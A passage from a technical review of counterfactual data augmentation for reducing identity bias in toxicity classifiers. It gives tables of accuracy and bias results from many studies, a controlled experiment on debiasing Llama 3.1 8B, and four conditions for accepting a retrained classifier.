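| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, penalty on likely swaps, Gab | F1 73.3 → 73.3 | Spread in false positives 6.6 → 2.4 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava, last layer only | Accuracy 92.6% → 91.0% | Worst-group accuracy 59.0% → 71.8% |
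| Zhou and colleagues, relabelling | F1 92.3 → 91.6 | False positives on African American English 16.8% → 12.7% |
| **Sentences from people, word lists or random edits** | | |
| Dixon and colleagues, Wikipedia text | AUC 0.960 → 0.959 | Spread in false positives down 29% |
| Park and colleagues, gender swaps | AUC 0.887 → 0.879 | Gap in false positives 0.254 → 0.040 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, long list, hate speech | AUC 0.828 → 0.806 | Score change after a swap 0.067 → 0.031 |
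| Wang and colleagues, race swaps | Accuracy 78.4% → 76.8% | Score change after a swap 3.17 → 0.50; gap in false positives 0.50 → 5.88 |
| Tokpo and Calders, word list, Jigsaw | Accuracy 88.5% → 90.3% | Gap in true positives 0.120 → 0.010 |
| Sen and colleagues, human flips, sexist tweets | Macro-F1 0.57 → 0.65 | False positives 16% → 37% |
| Casula and Tonelli, random edits (EDA) | F1 0.652 → 0.714 | Gap between best and worst groups on HateCheck 0.15 → 0.24 |
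| **Sentences from language models** | | |
| Qian and colleagues, identity swaps | Average score 84.3 → 83.9 | Predictions changed by a swap 4.7% → 3.2% |
| Tokpo and Calders, FairFlow with a hand-made list, Jigsaw | Accuracy 88.5% → 90.8% | Gap in true positives 0.120 → 0.005 |
| Bauer and colleagues, free choice of group | F1 about the same | Score change on harmless templates 0.36 → 0.011; on toxic templates 0.11 → 0.26 |
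| Van Supranes and colleagues, GENES, LatentHate | F1 0.681 → 0.578 | False positives 39% → 70% |
| Sturman and colleagues, hate | Precision-recall area down 1.8% | Counterfactual variance down 66% |
| Avitan and colleagues, MiMiC+ | Accuracy 86.4% → 85.8% | Gender gap 14.3 → 10.6 |
| *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation* | Accuracy 96.7% → 99.1% | Gender gap 7.2 → 1.9, probably on different test sets |

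Most identity swaps lower overall performance by less than about two points, whether people or software wrote them. In rows with two measures of bias, one often improves while the other gets worse, so the rows with only one measure may hide similar problems. Where researchers tried both word-list swaps and a language model's rewrites on the same data (Tokpo and Calders; Bauer and colleagues), the language model had no clear advantage in fairness.

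### Comparing with the right control

Extra training can also produce an apparent improvement. Görge and colleagues tested this in December 2025 on three language models that write text, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on text with sentences about women added and strong stereotypes removed. As a control, which many earlier studies had left out, they trained copies of the same models on a similar amount of the original text.

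The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first test, the model compares a stereotyped sentence with an alternative, and a score of 50% means no preference. In the other two, it completes sentences such as "The nurse is a", and the figures show the share of gendered words that matched the stereotype, calculated from the paper's bias scores.

| Further training | Stereotyped sentence preferred | Male words, typically male jobs | Female words, typically female jobs |
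|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 79% | 71% |
| Original text | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Text with word-list swaps | 63% | 36% | 85% |
| Text with checked swaps | 63% | 53% | 74% |

Training on the checked swaps seems to have slightly reduced the preference for stereotyped sentences compared with no further training, but training on the original text reduced it more. Across the standard bias benchmarks and the three models, the debiased text did not reliably do better than the original text.

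The swaps did have an effect in the sentence-completion test. The model's completions became nearly gender-balanced for typically male jobs, but they used even more female words for typically female jobs. Görge and colleagues had added only female versions of sentences about men, so female words became more common everywhere. Swapping in both directions would probably have avoided some of this.

These results are for language models that write text, and a classifier trained on labelled examples may respond differently. The same control is easy to run for a classifier, though, by training one copy on the original data for as many updates as another gets on the enlarged data.

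### When to accept a retrained classifier

A developer should write down the rule before seeing the results, because with enough measures one of them will usually improve. The rule needs at least four classifiers: the current one, a control with extra training on the original data, one with a cheap remedy such as word swaps or rebalancing, and one trained on the generated sentences. Each needs its own threshold, chosen on human-written validation data. The developer should accept the last classifier only if it meets all of these conditions:

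1. **The bias it was meant to fix is smaller than in both the current classifier and the control.** The difference should be larger than chance and appear in several training runs with different random starting points.
2. **No group's false positive or false negative rate rises by more than a set margin**, such as two points. The race swaps of Wang and colleagues would probably fail here.
3. **The total harm from errors does not rise on ordinary text.** If a false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a miss costs $c_{FN}$, then $c_{FP}\,\Delta FP + c_{FN}\,\Delta FN$ must be zero or less, where $\Delta$ is the change in the number of errors.
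4. **It does better than the cheap remedy.** If the two are about equal, the developer should use the cheap one.

In the example with 50 ambiguous posts, the new classifier meets the third condition only if a false positive is at least 1.5 times as harmful as a miss. That might be true for a site that deletes flagged posts automatically, but it might not be for one that sends them to a moderator. With the label flips of Sen and colleagues, the classifier caught 31 more sexist tweets per 1,000 but also produced 189 more false positives, so a miss would have to be about six times as harmful as a false positive to justify the change.

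The second condition requires a large test set. With 250 harmless texts about each of two groups and false positive rates near 10%, the margin of error on the gap is about five points. Reducing it to two points takes about 1,700 texts per group. Wang and colleagues used validation sets of 200 to 500 comments and found that gaps in error rates on those sets predicted the ranking of classifiers on the test set no better than chance. The average score change after a swap predicted the same measure on the test set much better.

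Comparing two classifiers takes fewer examples when both are tested on the same texts, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the difference between them. Suppose the old classifier wrongly flags 60 harmless posts about a group that the new one doesn't, and the new one wrongly flags 35 that the old one doesn't. The new classifier then wrongly flags 25 fewer posts overall, with a margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{60+35}$, or 19, so the improvement is probably real.

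If a classifier fails, the failed condition suggests what to change. If the classifier misses more abuse of one group, the developer should add toxic examples about that group or give the harmless ones less weight. If the control does equally well, the generated sentences added nothing, and the developer should recheck which cue the classifier relies on before generating more.
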